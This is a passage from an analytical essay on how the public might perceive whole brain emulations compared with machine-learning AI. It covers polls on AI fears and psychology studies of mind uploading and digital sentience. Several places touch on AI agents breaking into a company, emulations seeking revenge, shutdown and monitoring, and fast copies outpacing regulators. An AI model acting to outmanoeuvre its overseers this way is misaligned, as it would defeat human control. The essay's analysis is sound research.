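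The fear of misuse is awkward for supporters of emulations, because they offer human motives as a safeguard and this is a fear of human motives. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS found the same order when it asked about each danger separately, although most people worried about both.

An emulation could refuse an order that a machine-learning AI would carry out. That protection is real but weak if the owner can restore the emulation to an earlier state or copy a more obliging person. It is weaker still against foreign enemies. In a 2025 Gallup poll covered by Semafor, nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. A hostile state would presumably emulate its own hackers, and the emulations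 would remain loyal to it.

People would fear for their jobs at least as much with emulations as with machine-learning AI. By definition, an emulation can do the mental work of the person it came from, and once it exists, another copy needs only computing power. Machine-learning AI may leave some office jobs to people because it does them badly, but an emulated accountant could do all the desk work that the original accountant could.

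Voters also seem to see human competitors as a threat. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 74% said the same of competition from foreign workers. People might resent emulations both as a technology and as an inexhaustible supply of cheap labour. Whether emulations would be cheaper than foreign workers depends partly on their rights, since without rights they could work for nothing. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on computer systems capable of subjective experience, who expected public support for giving such minds full civil rights to remain limited. The experts were told to assume that the first such mind would be a machine-learning system, so emulations might get more support.

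People also seem to worry more about work than about loss of control. In research published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, a pollster asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. Loss of control also comes second in Quinnipiac's comparison, and it is the fear that emulations address most directly.

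Emulations would probably not escape the fear of concentrated power either. In a survey of more than 1,400 Californians by the advocacy group TechEquity, 59% said AI would mostly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. Scanning a brain and running the emulation would need expensive equipment and very large computers, so the first owners of emulations might well be the companies that now own AI, whose leaders most Americans distrust. Emulations could spread power more widely only if the people scanned, or the emulations themselves, kept some control over the copies. No poll has tested whether the public would believe a promise of such control.

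Deception is harder to judge because the word covers several things. Futurism reports that political chaos, such as AI-made disinformation from America's rivals, was the most common worry in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of over 4,400 adults, with 77% concerned. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears asked about AI for the first time in April 2026. AI harming the political process ranked third among all the fears listed, behind corrupt officials and a world war, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, according to the Greek site Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*.

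Switching to emulations would remove some falsehoods that AI produces by mistake, but emulations could lie as well as people do, and a campaign could run thousands of copies of its most persuasive canvasser. Emulations might also create a new kind of fraud. Deepfakes, convincing fake recordings of real people, were the top concern in the TechEquity survey. Unlike a deepfake, a stolen emulation of a senator would have her private memories and answer questions as she would.

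Some people fear becoming unable to decide anything without AI. Emulations could create the same dependence. People can rely too heavily on a wise human adviser, and would do so more easily if she were always available and thought a thousand times faster than they did.

### The case that people would welcome a human alternative

Many people want a human involved even if performance suffers somewhat. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked respondents whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than humans. 3% chose AI alone, 81% wanted both AI and a human, and 14% wanted only the human. Quinnipiac also found that 80% would not take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor, as TechSpot reports. In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays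 under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

There is an opening for emulations in these results. People want much of what advanced AI promises, including medical discoveries and a continued lead over China, and they want humans in charge of it. Emulations appear to offer both. Unlike a plain pause, they would also give a public that already favours a slowdown something to wait for.

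The choice would be different from the one in past surveys. AIMS asked people about uploading as a practice that society could do without. A government proposing to wait for emulations would be asking them to choose between emulated people and machine-learning AI, whose agents had already broken into a company. Someone who dislikes uploading might still prefer it to that alternative, just as people who dislike nuclear power may accept it when the alternative is coal.

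The medical result is weaker support than it first looks, though. Nearly six times as many people wanted a human working with AI as wanted a human alone, so most wanted a human to check the AI rather than replace it. They may also have valued things about a doctor that an emulation would lack, such as a licence that can be revoked or physical presence. An emulation could fill the human role only for people who already thought of it as human.

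### The case that the fear would spread

People fear AI for many reasons and move easily from one to another. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. When the subject turns to human control, he brings up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill people. This is only one interview, but in the polls, majorities are also worried about hacking, jobs, politics and their own independence. Someone with this many fears about AI could understand emulations correctly and still fear them, since the evidence on the previous pages suggests that most of the same reasons would apply.

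Surveys by Pauketat and colleagues suggest that human qualities in a machine don't reliably calm people either, since a majority of respondents supported banning sentient AI. The experts in Caviola and Saad's study judged brain simulations the kind of computer system most likely to be sentient.

People's distrust of AI companies and governments could extend to emulations. Pauketat reports that trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems helps predict whether people support bans and slowdowns, as does their perception of AI's risks. If AI companies built the first emulations under the same regulators, people would have little reason to judge emulations afresh.

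People might fear emulations more at first because they had no experience with them. In the Chapman survey, 55% of people who never used AI feared its effect on politics, compared with 46% of those who used it every week. This gap doesn't prove that using AI reduces fear, since fearful people may avoid it. But almost nobody would have met an emulation when they first appeared, so early opinion would depend heavily on news reports and what people already associated with the idea.

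The fear may not spread evenly. Pauketat also reports that autonomy and sentience in AI provoke distinct reactions, so people can respond to what a system is like as well as to the label "AI". They might therefore not fear an emulation as an alien mind if it spoke and remembered like someone's neighbour. That difference should matter most to the 33% in Quinnipiac's poll who worry most about autonomous agents. The 52% who worry more about what humans will do with AI could see an emulation as another human to worry about, with human motives and a computer's advantages.

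## Who approves of mind uploading, who condemns it, and why?

Polls about AI mostly measure fear, but psychologists at the University of Helsinki have studied moral approval of mind uploading, and Thornton and colleagues asked people about their own willingness to upload. Neither group asked whether people would feel safe living alongside uploads, so their results bear on perceived safety only through the reasons people seem to have for approving of uploading or condemning it. Several of those reasons have little to do with danger, and people who hold them might object to emulations even if engineers showed that they were safe.

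### The story and the questions

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave 952 people in four studies a short story about a scientist who uploads himself. He injects himself with microscopic machines that replace the neurons in his brain one at a time, copying the workings of each to a computer. Once they have replaced the last neuron, the machines shut down, his body goes limp and he wakes up inside the computer.

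The team used the story again in *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), which prints that version in full. It is set in 2050, when Henry Willington, a 42-year-old former professor, wants to be the first person to make the transfer. Permits for human experiments would take a long time and he trusts his technique, so he goes ahead alone in his office.

Readers then answered nine questions about how moral, acceptable and appealing Henry's decision was, whether it made them angry, whether the law should allow it and whether he deserved punishment. None were about what he might do next or whether he was a risk to anyone else. The studies also leave out speedup and copying. The story ends as soon as Henry wakes up, and the researchers chose a method that destroys the brain so that readers wouldn't have to think about two Henrys.

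The 2018 participants were 268 Americans recruited through Amazon's paid-task website Mechanical Turk, two groups of visitors (160 and 221 people) to a public library in Espoo, Finland, and 303 Finnish students who answered online. All were volunteers, and the researchers thought they were probably more curious than average. Samples like these can show what kinds of people approve more than others, but not what share of the public approves.

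### Purity and disgust

Concern with purity was the most consistent source of condemnation. The researchers measured it with a standard questionnaire on moral values, in which people score high on purity if they agree, for example, that chastity is an important virtue. The table shows how much approval, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed for each extra point on a trait, with other traits held constant. The American study scored disapproval, so its signs are reversed here.

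| Trait | Americans (268) | Library visitors (160) | Library visitors (221) | Students (303) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern with purity | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Sexual disgust | Not reported | Not measured | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Religiosity | −0.11 | About zero | Not reported | Not measured |
| Fear of death | Not measured | Not measured | +0.11 (could be chance) | Not measured |

These effects are modest. Two library visitors three points apart on purity would differ by about 0.8 of a point in approval. People more familiar with science fiction tended to approve more in all four samples, but even with this and every other useful trait included, the analyses explained at most about a third of the differences between people.

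Sexual disgust is how repelled someone feels by things like overhearing strangers having sex. It predicted condemnation in both studies that tested it, and again in the 2021 study of 1,007 people, where its correlation with approval was −0.32. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) Disgust at mould, sores and dirt had no detectable link in 2018 and only a weak one in 2021, at −0.08. This kind of disgust protects people from infection, so it is the most closely tied to physical danger. The weakness of the link suggests that readers weren't reacting to the tiny machines as a health hazard.

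Nobody knows why sexual disgust should matter. In a University of Helsinki press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Michael Laakasuo suggests that digital minds could multiply by division, as amoebas do, and so make sex obsolete. But the story mentions neither reproduction nor a second copy, so readers would have had to think of this themselves. The 2018 paper suggests instead that people oppose treating a mind as an object, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

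Participants did not usually react with strong disgust. Their average ratings of how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were fell below 3 out of 7. In the studies, more easily disgusted people condemned uploading more, but this is compatible with most people feeling little disgust.

People who object to mind uploading on grounds of purity would not necessarily fear an upload. Good safety tests would do little to win over someone who finds uploading degrading, because her objection is not about danger. People who find uploads repellent might also readily believe bad reports about them, but the Helsinki studies did not test this.

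In both library studies, people who put more weight on caring for others and avoiding harm condemned the scientist more, by about a quarter of a point for each point on the scale. This is the best hint of a concern about harm, but Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that it was probably a false positive because the link was too weak to separate from chance among the Americans and the students. They may have dismissed it too quickly, since the estimates pointed the same way in all four samples, as they would if the effect were small but real. Even if it is real, these readers may have been worried about harm to the scientist rather than harm from him.

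### Does it matter where the mind ends up?

The first library study also included an experiment. Each participant read one of four versions of the story, in which the scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The researchers expected people to be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee because those two are more like us, but the destination made no detectable difference. They concluded that people condemn transferring a mind, wherever it goes.

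With about 40 readers for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Readers also judged the scientist's decision rather than the being that resulted. A reader could think it equally wrong to move into a computer or an android and still feel far less safe around one of them.

The second library study varied whether the scientist's heart stopped or kept beating after his brain activity stopped, and whether the story described his feelings inside the computer. Neither change affected approval. This time he swallowed the machines in a capsule, and purity still predicted condemnation, so the needle in the first version was probably not the reason for the link.

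### Religion, death and the sense that life matters

Religious Americans condemned the scientist more than other Americans did, even after accounting for their concern with purity. In the first library study, religious Finns also condemned him more, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for moral values. Finland is far more secular than the United States, and being religious may mean something different there.

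Older people approved less in the American study and both library studies. Approval was about 0.02 points lower for each extra year of age, or about 0.6 points lower over 30 years. The difference shrank or disappeared when the researchers controlled for values, disgust and familiarity with science fiction, so age itself probably matters less than the attitudes that tend to come with it.

By contrast, library visitors who feared death more approved of uploading slightly more, by 0.15 of a point for each point of fear, although this fell to 0.11 and could have been chance once the analysis included sexual disgust. Only one of the four studies measured fear of death. People who fear death plausibly approve because the scientist's mind survives the loss of his body. That doesn't show they think uploads are safe, since a person who hopes to escape death by uploading has a reason to support the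 technology whatever she thinks of the risk to others.

In the same study, the researchers report that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more, and infer that people see uploading as life extension rather than death. But they also describe a higher score on their suicide scale as greater acceptance of suicide. If that description is right, people who were more accepting of suicide were also more accepting of uploading. Either way, the link disappeared when the analysis included purity and the other moral values. It is therefore still unclear whether people see this kind of uploading as suicide.

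In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues looked more closely at beliefs about death, using unpublished answers from the same 1,007 people as the 2021 study. They had not planned this analysis in advance. Approval averaged 4.58 out of 7 among people who thought the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were uncertain and 3.91 among those who believed in some form of afterlife.

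Even the believers were close to the midpoint of 4, and the average for the whole sample works out at about 4.2. This looks milder than the 59% opposition in AIMS. That may be partly because the sample came from Prolific and about two thirds of it called themselves atheists or agnostics. The questions also differ, and plenty of people might let one man risk his own brain but still not want uploading to become a normal part of life.

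Approval was also lower among people who felt that their lives mattered. The questionnaire measured this feeling separately from having goals and understanding one's life, with statements such as one saying that one's life matters even in a universe this big. Mattering had a correlation of −0.19 with approval. The other two had correlations below 0.1 in size and did not help predict approval once mattering was included in the analysis. The link between mattering and lower approval held for believers, non-believers and the uncertain. It was steepest among the uncertain, whose approval fell by 0.28 of a point for each point of mattering, compared with 0.18 for non-believers, but the margins of error overlap so much that the difference may well be due to chance.

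People who expect an afterlife, or expect to leave something behind, understandably have less use for uploading, but that alone doesn't explain why they condemn it. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues point out that most people who don't need glasses don't object to others wearing them. They suggest that believers may see uploading as suicide, a violation of the natural order or a usurpation of God's authority over life and death. Some participants in Thornton and colleagues' study said something similar, including one who wrote that "we should not try to be God".

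These objections would affect perceived safety differently. If uploading is suicide, the danger is to the person who uploads. "Playing God" is less clear, because it can mean trespassing on God's authority or meddling with something nobody can control, and only the second is a fear about safety. The safety case for emulations also depends on their keeping the person's conscience, and a believer who suspects that the soul stays behind would have reason to doubt that they do.

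### Why do manipulative people approve more?

The 2021 study tested whether uploading would appeal most to callous people who want power, as some AI safety researchers fear. Laakasuo and colleagues measured three "dark" personality traits in 1,007 native English speakers. One was Machiavellianism, a calculating and self-interested disposition. People who score high on it agree with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way".

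Machiavellian people approved of Henry's decision somewhat more than others (a correlation of 0.18). Machiavellianism accounts for only about 3% of the differences in approval, so approval of uploading is a poor guide to whether someone is manipulative. People more willing to sacrifice one life to save several in moral dilemmas also approved more (0.26). Conservatives approved less, and sexual disgust still predicted approval after the researchers controlled for politics.

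Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that psychopathy, which involves impulsiveness and lack of concern for others, would go with approval of mind uploading. It did at first, but the link faded when they simplified their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism in its place, and that link held through several changes to the model, including one that added all three dark traits together. Because they hadn't predicted this link, it still needs a new study designed to test it.

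Henry's conduct makes the finding harder to interpret. He skips the permits and experiments in secret, so readers who don't mind bending rules have a reason to approve that is unrelated to uploading. Some of the people who wanted to punish him may also have been objecting to an unauthorised experiment rather than to uploading. A version in which Henry had official permission would help separate attitudes to rule-breaking from attitudes to uploading, but the 2021 study used only one version.

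The results support the worry about selfish people exploiting the technology less strongly than the researchers conclude. Only one of the nine questions, on how appealing the decision was, came close to asking whether readers would want to do the same, and none asked what they would do with the power. Still, if manipulative people approve of uploading because they see an advantage over others, their approval would be a poor sign that they think it is safe. They might favour it because they think a powerful upload would be hard to resist.

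### How many would upload if they were dying?

Thornton and colleagues asked 128 people, recruited through Prolific, about uploading themselves. Participants spent an average of 71 minutes on a website called "Afterlives", answering questions as they followed the stories of two uploaded men. The site told these stories through clips from *Upload*, a television comedy about a digital afterlife that only the rich can afford, and *Soma*, a video game in which scanned minds are almost all that remains of humanity. 38% said they would upload if their bodies were dying, and a sizeable share were unsure.

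In an online survey of 82 people that Thornton ran in 2020, just over a quarter were willing. The 2024 paper presents the difference as part of a significant rise in favourable attitudes, but the two figures can't show a trend. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size between groups this small roughly 5 to 10 times in 100. The groups also contained different people, and the paper reports no attempt to match them. People who sign up for a study of this length may be more curious about future technology than most.

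The website is a further problem because its visitors spent much of an hour with two sympathetic uploads before they answered. Thornton and colleagues had no control group of similar people who answered the same question without seeing the clips, so nobody can tell how many of the 38% were already willing, or whether the bleak scenes from *Soma* put some people off. The researchers acknowledge that the clips may have biased the answers.

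Participants' willingness to upload came with reservations. Most were troubled by the thought of no longer being strictly human, and most were noticeably concerned that the upload would not truly be them, although 28% would accept surviving as a copy. A majority still thought the new existence would be worth living, especially if they could stay close to loved ones. When asked to choose between living forever and a fixed extension, 41% preferred the extension. Many of them feared that an endless life would be lonely or boring, with no way out.

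The question also biases answers towards uploading by making death the alternative. A person might take any chance of survival for herself and still dread a world full of other people's uploads. Conversely, one participant who saw "a charm in becoming compost" would presumably turn uploading down but might have no fear of uploaded neighbours.

### Danger to uploads and danger from them

Thornton and colleagues came closest to the subject of safety when they asked which drawbacks worried people most. Participants ranked their top three from a list, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Mental abuse or torture scored highest with 95 points, followed by the fear that life would lose its meaning with 71. The table groups the whole list by what is at stake, using categories that are not the researchers' own.

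| What is at stake | Worries and points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The upload's own safety | Mental abuse or torture 95, hacking or lack of privacy 66, ownership of one's mind 64, hardware failure 40 | 265 |
| Identity and a life worth having | Loss of meaning 71, being just a copy 66, having no body 36, lack of sensory input 9 | 182 |
| Religion and nature | Against religious or spiritual beliefs 64, against natural laws 57, life should be finite 30 | 151 |
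| Other people's safety | Corrupt or evil minds preserved 38, impact on humanity as a species 32 | 70 |
| Fairness | Access only for the rich and powerful 49 | 49 |

Worries about what uploads might do to everyone else received about a tenth of the points, and worries about what might happen to an upload received nearly four times as many. People seem to imagine uploads as possible victims far more than as threats. If so, that is some reason to expect the public to find emulations less frightening than AI.

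However, the list and the website both made that answer more likely. Only two of the fourteen options concerned danger to others, and one of those, the impact on humanity, could refer to a gradual loss of what makes us human. The options did not include uploads taking people's jobs, outthinking them or refusing to be switched off. Participants had also just followed two uploaded men through their troubles, and several questions had asked them to imagine being uploads themselves. People who imagine being uploads will naturally worry about who controls the computer. If they had instead imagined being an upload's neighbour or co-worker, they might have ranked the dangers differently.

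Even worries about uploads as victims could become worries about everyone else's safety. Hacking came joint third on the list, with ownership of one's mind close behind. An intruder who can read an upload's memories may also be able to change its loyalties, and an owner who can torture an upload can threaten it until it obeys. People with these fears already doubt that an uploaded mind would stay under its own control, so they would have good reason to doubt that its original human values would keep others safe.

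## Would people see an emulation as a person or as a machine?

Whether people imagine uploads as victims or as threats probably depends on what kind of thing they think an upload is. Psychologists call this judgement mind perception, meaning how far people credit something with mental abilities. They usually sort these abilities into two dimensions, agency and experience. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes agency as the capacity to act in ways such as remembering, planning and controlling one's own behaviour, and experience as the capacity to feel things such as pain, joy, fear and hunger. People tend to rate a dog high on experience and low on agency, a robot moderate on agency and low on experience, and a typical human high on both. Some researchers find one or three dimensions instead.

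An accurate emulation would plan and remember as well as the person it was copied from, so people who saw one at work would have little reason to deny its agency. They could much more easily deny that it feels anything, and they would then class it with robots.

The distinction matters because people trust, blame and bargain with one another but expect machines to obey. Suppose an emulated engineer refuses an order to help with a cyberattack. An observer may credit her with a conscience or report a fault, depending on whether they see her as a person or a machine. The safety case for emulations depends on human motives, so it will do little to persuade anyone who doesn't believe emulations have them.

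Seeing an emulation as a person also has a drawback for safety. Bradley and Saad warn that aligning an AI may involve mistreating it if it merits moral consideration. The repeated restarting and testing that Salamon counts as an advantage may look cruel to people who regard the emulation as a person. Researchers have measured sympathy for digital brains and belief that they have feelings, but not whether people would trust one.

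### Sympathy for copied brains

The best evidence that people would treat an emulation as more than a machine comes from the main 2023 AIMS survey, in which exact digital brain copies ranked first for moral concern. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report an average rating of 3.43 out of 5 for the brain copies and 2.90 for complex language algorithms, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

The ranking is more useful than the scores. A score of 3.43 is not far above the middle of the scale, so respondents felt moderate concern for a copied brain, probably much less than they would feel for a neighbour. Scores also depend a good deal on who answers. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that average moral concern for AI was 2.94 in the usual AIMS sample and 2.51 on Prolific. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between brain copies and language algorithms.

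The word "exact" may also have helped the brain copies, since an exact copy would have none of the gaps or manual repairs that a real emulation would probably have.

*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a study by Caviola and Allen in which participants judged a "digital human" to be only about half as sentient as a biological human, even though they were told that the two had exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure. That is still far more sentience than people attribute to today's AI. In a different study by the same pair, participants gave a version of GPT-4 an average of 9.5 on a scale where 100 meant a human capacity to suffer.

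### The colleague who ranked with an ant

Experiments by Ladak and Caviola provide much stronger evidence that people would see an emulation as a machine. Participants imagined that it was 2200 and that they had just spent an hour on a video call with Emma, a new colleague who was warm, friendly and indistinguishable from a human. (She is unrelated to the Emma in Bradley and Saad's story.) They then learned that Emma was an advanced AI designed to replicate human psychology, and that experts all agreed she had real feelings.

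Participants rated Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human from 0 to 100 on how far each had real feelings, desires and other mental states. Emma scored lower than the ant, and 70% of participants credited the ant with more sentience than her. The researchers tried to make her more convincing in four further versions. The table gives the results as Caviola reports them.

| What participants read about Emma | Her average rating |
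|---|---|
| One-hour video call with an advanced AI | Below an ant |
| Regular contact for a whole year | Below an ant |
| A digital replica of a biological human, with all the brain capacities that make people sentient | Level with an ant |
| A robotic body that perfectly resembles a human one | Level with an ant |
| A biological body, with a chip holding an exact replica of a human brain | Roughly level with an ant |

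The third version describes Emma as a whole brain emulation. Participants heard that her mind worked like a human's and that every expert believed she had feelings, but on average they still rated her far below a chimpanzee. This suggests that the public may not welcome emulations as people.

However, many people gave the more advanced systems very low ratings while others gave very high ones, according to the abstract of *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which covers five experiments of this kind with 3,455 participants in total. The average of "about as sentient as an ant" may therefore describe hardly anyone's opinion. In a country with emulations, one large group might think they feel nothing and a smaller group might think they are people, and the two would disagree about nearly every rule for handling them.

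The same abstract reports that an exact digital copy of a human brain did raise ratings, as did a physical body and an emotional connection. But the largest increase came when the AI had gradually changed from a human into its present form while keeping its memories and other psychological traits. A mind's origin seems to matter to people at least as much as how closely it matches a brain. Emma was a stranger with no past, and nobody knows how participants would rate an emulation of someone with a known history, such as a retired schoolteacher whose former pupils could ask her about their classes.

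Henry's upload in the Helsinki studies was also gradual, but uploading someone by scanning their dead brain would not be. The public would hear of a death and then of a program that claimed to be the dead person. This is closer to the replica version of Emma than to the gradual one. If the method of uploading matters as much as these results suggest, the most practical way to make emulations may also be among the least convincing.

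### Why people doubt that digital minds feel

Many of Ladak and Caviola's participants said they gave Emma low ratings because she was not biological. Giving her a biological body made no difference, presumably because her brain was still a chip. Caviola suggests other possible reasons, including a belief that sentience requires a soul or that nothing artificial can be sentient. Better engineering would not remove these doubts, because an emulation is artificial and digital however good the scan.

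He also suggests that people may fail to imagine Emma accurately. Readers of a short description may picture something slightly robotic even when the text rules it out, and reading a sentence about working with her for a year is not like doing it. People who had worked with an emulation for that long might well change their minds.

Answers about digital sentience already vary with the question. In Ladak and Caviola's study, 44% said AI could never have feelings, 31% were uncertain and 25% thought it possible. But when Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 750 Americans for a more abstract forecast, the median answer was a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050 and a 90% chance by the end of the century. In the 2024 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that 17% believed sentient AI already existed and another 38% were unsure. People seem more willing to accept that some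 machine will have feelings than that a particular one does. A government that introduced an actual emulation would be presenting people with a particular one, as the researchers did when they introduced Emma.

Experts are more likely than the public to think a computer could be conscious. In an interview for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, Caviola said that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. The experts he surveyed with Saad gave a median probability of 90% that some computer system could have subjective experience, and they ranked brain simulations highest. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

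Expert endorsement might narrow this gap, but not by much. In one comparison, endorsement changed ratings of an AI's sentience by about five points out of 100. Researchers who said an emulation had feelings would probably persuade few people, and might persuade even fewer if they worked for the company that owned it.

The AIMS result, where brain copies attract more concern than any other AI, appears to conflict with the ant-level rating for Emma. One explanation is that people can feel concern for something without believing that it feels. Participants in Allen and Caviola's GPT-4 study could earn extra money by "hurting" the AI, which described its pain at length and begged them to stop. After the game they rated its capacity to suffer at only 15 out of 100, yet they had given up the money in about two rounds in five. Many explained that hurting it was just wrong, or that it would reflect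 badly on their character. AIMS respondents may likewise have been describing how a decent person behaves towards a copied brain, with no firm view on whether it can feel.

### Does seeming human make a mind seem safe?

Experiments on AI suggest that whether people relax around a humanlike digital mind, as supporters of emulations might hope, depends on which human quality they notice. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did. Describing it as autonomous made people see AI as more of a threat, while describing it as sentient had no consistent effect on threat.

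An emulation would be both sentient and autonomous. People might also infer one quality from the other. Participants who read that an AI was sentient tended to assume that it was more autonomous too, though the reverse inference was weaker. Convincing the public that an emulation has feelings could therefore make it seem more autonomous, and autonomy frightened people more than sentience did.

Participants read about one AI but rated the threat from AI in general, so the experiments don't show how dangerous they thought that particular AI was. Describing the AI as autonomous didn't change which policies people supported, and describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects. The most important limitation is that the experiments described an AI, and readers might not have found its autonomy alarming if they had learned that the same mind had once been human.

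Earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues review points towards more fear. People found an AI that could both think and feel scarier than one that could do only one of these. Machines that seem to have minds can also provoke the "uncanny valley" reaction, an unease at something almost but not quite human, which can lead people to reject them. An early emulation might be especially likely to provoke it. If the modellers had slightly mistuned one class of synapse, the emulation might laugh at the wrong moments, and the original person's friends would be the most likely to notice and find this eerie.

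People may also feel that a humanlike machine threatens what makes humans special. In one study in the review, describing robots as autonomous made people see more threat to human uniqueness and identity, as well as to safety and resources, and made them more willing to halt robotics research. Other work describes an "AI effect", in which people look for new ways to separate humans from machines that share human attributes. An emulation might threaten human uniqueness less than a robot does, because all her talents came from a human, or she might threaten it more, because a working emulation would suggest that a human mind never needed a human body. The low ratings for Emma could be a defence against that conclusion, but Ladak and Caviola's results can't separate this motive from sincere doubt.

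Greater ability can also make a mind seem colder. According to the same review, people who see an AI as autonomous credit it with more competence but less warmth and less capacity for pleasure and pain. If people judge improved humans the same way, an emulation whose owners had edited her to concentrate better might seem less of a person than the original, even if her feelings were unchanged. The same might be true of an emulation that simply ran faster. This could partly explain why 71% of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans, although nobody asked them whether they thought such humans would be cold.

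Some of the evidence is reassuring. Studies in the review link seeing a mind in an AI with trusting its moral decisions and being willing to cooperate with it. One used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. People trusted robots that expressed moral values more than robots that expressed emotions. This is encouraging for emulations because the case for their safety rests on conscience, and an emulation could point to decades of promises kept by the person she came from. It also suggests that stories about how much an emulation suffers or rejoices would be the wrong way to reassure people.

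But an emulation might get less credit for good behaviour than a human would. People attribute less moral character to AIs than to humans in the same virtuous or vicious scenarios. Someone who thinks of emulations as AIs could see one return a lost wallet and conclude that it was following its programming. People have also trusted emotion-reading chatbots more when they felt in control of them, which is how people come to trust a machine. They may want the same control over emulations, and an emulation that accepted it would give up much of the independence that lets a person refuse a bad order.

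### Threat and moral concern in AIMS

AIMS respondents who saw more threat in AI tended to show less moral concern for it. This correlation doesn't establish that sympathy reduces fear, so it doesn't show that people would fear brain copies least, even though brain copies attracted the most sympathy of any AI in the survey.

The correlation doesn't establish that, because fear could be reducing the sympathy instead. Caviola notes that people have often denied that animals have minds when admitting it would make eating them uncomfortable, and suggests that people may resist the idea of sentient AI partly because they fear what would follow if AIs had rights and power. Someone who expects to need to shut an AI down has a reason to believe that doing so would hurt nobody. A third factor, such as a general dislike of new technology, could also produce both answers.

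Comparisons between groups also don't fit the simple theory that sympathy reliably drives out fear, since the two sometimes rise or fall together. In 2024, the Prolific sample scored lower than the usual one on both moral concern and perceived threat. Between 2021 and 2023, the Sentience Institute found that perceived threat rose, as did mind perception and moral concern for animal-like companion robots.

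The experiments by Pauketat and colleagues are a better test because the researchers randomly assigned what each participant read. Describing an AI as autonomous raised both moral consideration and perceived threat, so sympathy and fear can evidently rise together. The AIMS correlation also concerns AI as a whole. To learn whether it holds for emulations, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they pity a copied brain and how much they fear it, which AIMS has not done.

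### Pitied and still feared

Sympathy and fear can therefore combine in several ways, each with different political consequences. Someone who sympathises with an emulation and doesn't fear her would see her as something like a disabled colleague who works from home. A plan to wait for emulations needs the public to react this way. Someone with neither reaction would see an emulation as office software. She might accept emulations easily but object to waiting decades for something she thinks she already has. People who feared emulations without sympathising with them would see them as they see any other AI. They would want strict control and a reliable off switch, and would have no moral objection to using either.

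There is good reason to expect people to both pity and fear emulations, which is the most awkward combination. The participants in Thornton and colleagues' study worried most about uploads suffering mental abuse or torture. Anyone who believes that companies will mistreat emulations, and that emulations can feel it, can also see why they might want revenge. This fear becomes more natural the more human people think emulations are, because people know how humans respond to captivity.

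People who both pity and fear emulations would have trouble accepting the usual safety measures, because they would dislike both confining emulations and leaving them free. Caviola and Saad's experts mentioned that monitoring and shutdown procedures could harm digital minds, which is one conflict between safety and welfare. Caviola also warns that people who see AIs as sentient may oppose strict alignment with human values as "brainwashing".

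The easiest way to satisfy both feelings is never to make an emulation. A ban would prevent emulations from suffering and protect everyone else from them, and voters would give up only a technology they have never used. That may be partly why the 70% who supported a ban on sentient AI did so, although the survey didn't ask for their reasons. Campaigners who try to win support for emulations by stressing how human they are could instead persuade people that nobody should create them.

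## Do copying and speed make emulations look more dangerous?

So far, study participants have judged only single emulations living at an ordinary pace. Emma was a colleague who joined a video call, and Henry was a man who woke up in a computer. Much of the expert worry is about many copies of one person, all thinking much faster than anybody around them. No known study has asked the public how safe they would feel living alongside such a group. The existing evidence is indirect. A few small studies have recorded how people feel about copies, and psychologists have tested whether unusual speed changes how much mind people see in something.

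### A thousand copies at a hundred times human speed

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a company runs 1,000 copies of one engineer at 100 times human speed. Each copy lives through 100 years in one calendar year, so together they do 100,000 person-years of work. If a regulator takes one day to answer a letter, each copy has 100 days to prepare her next move, and the group has about 274 person-years. During a 30-day public consultation, each copy has more than eight years.

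The company could get the same total from 100,000 copies at ordinary speed, but each would have only a day to think before the regulator replied. A single emulation at a speedup of 100 would do only 100 person-years of work in a year, but she could spend all of it on a problem that a team couldn't split up.

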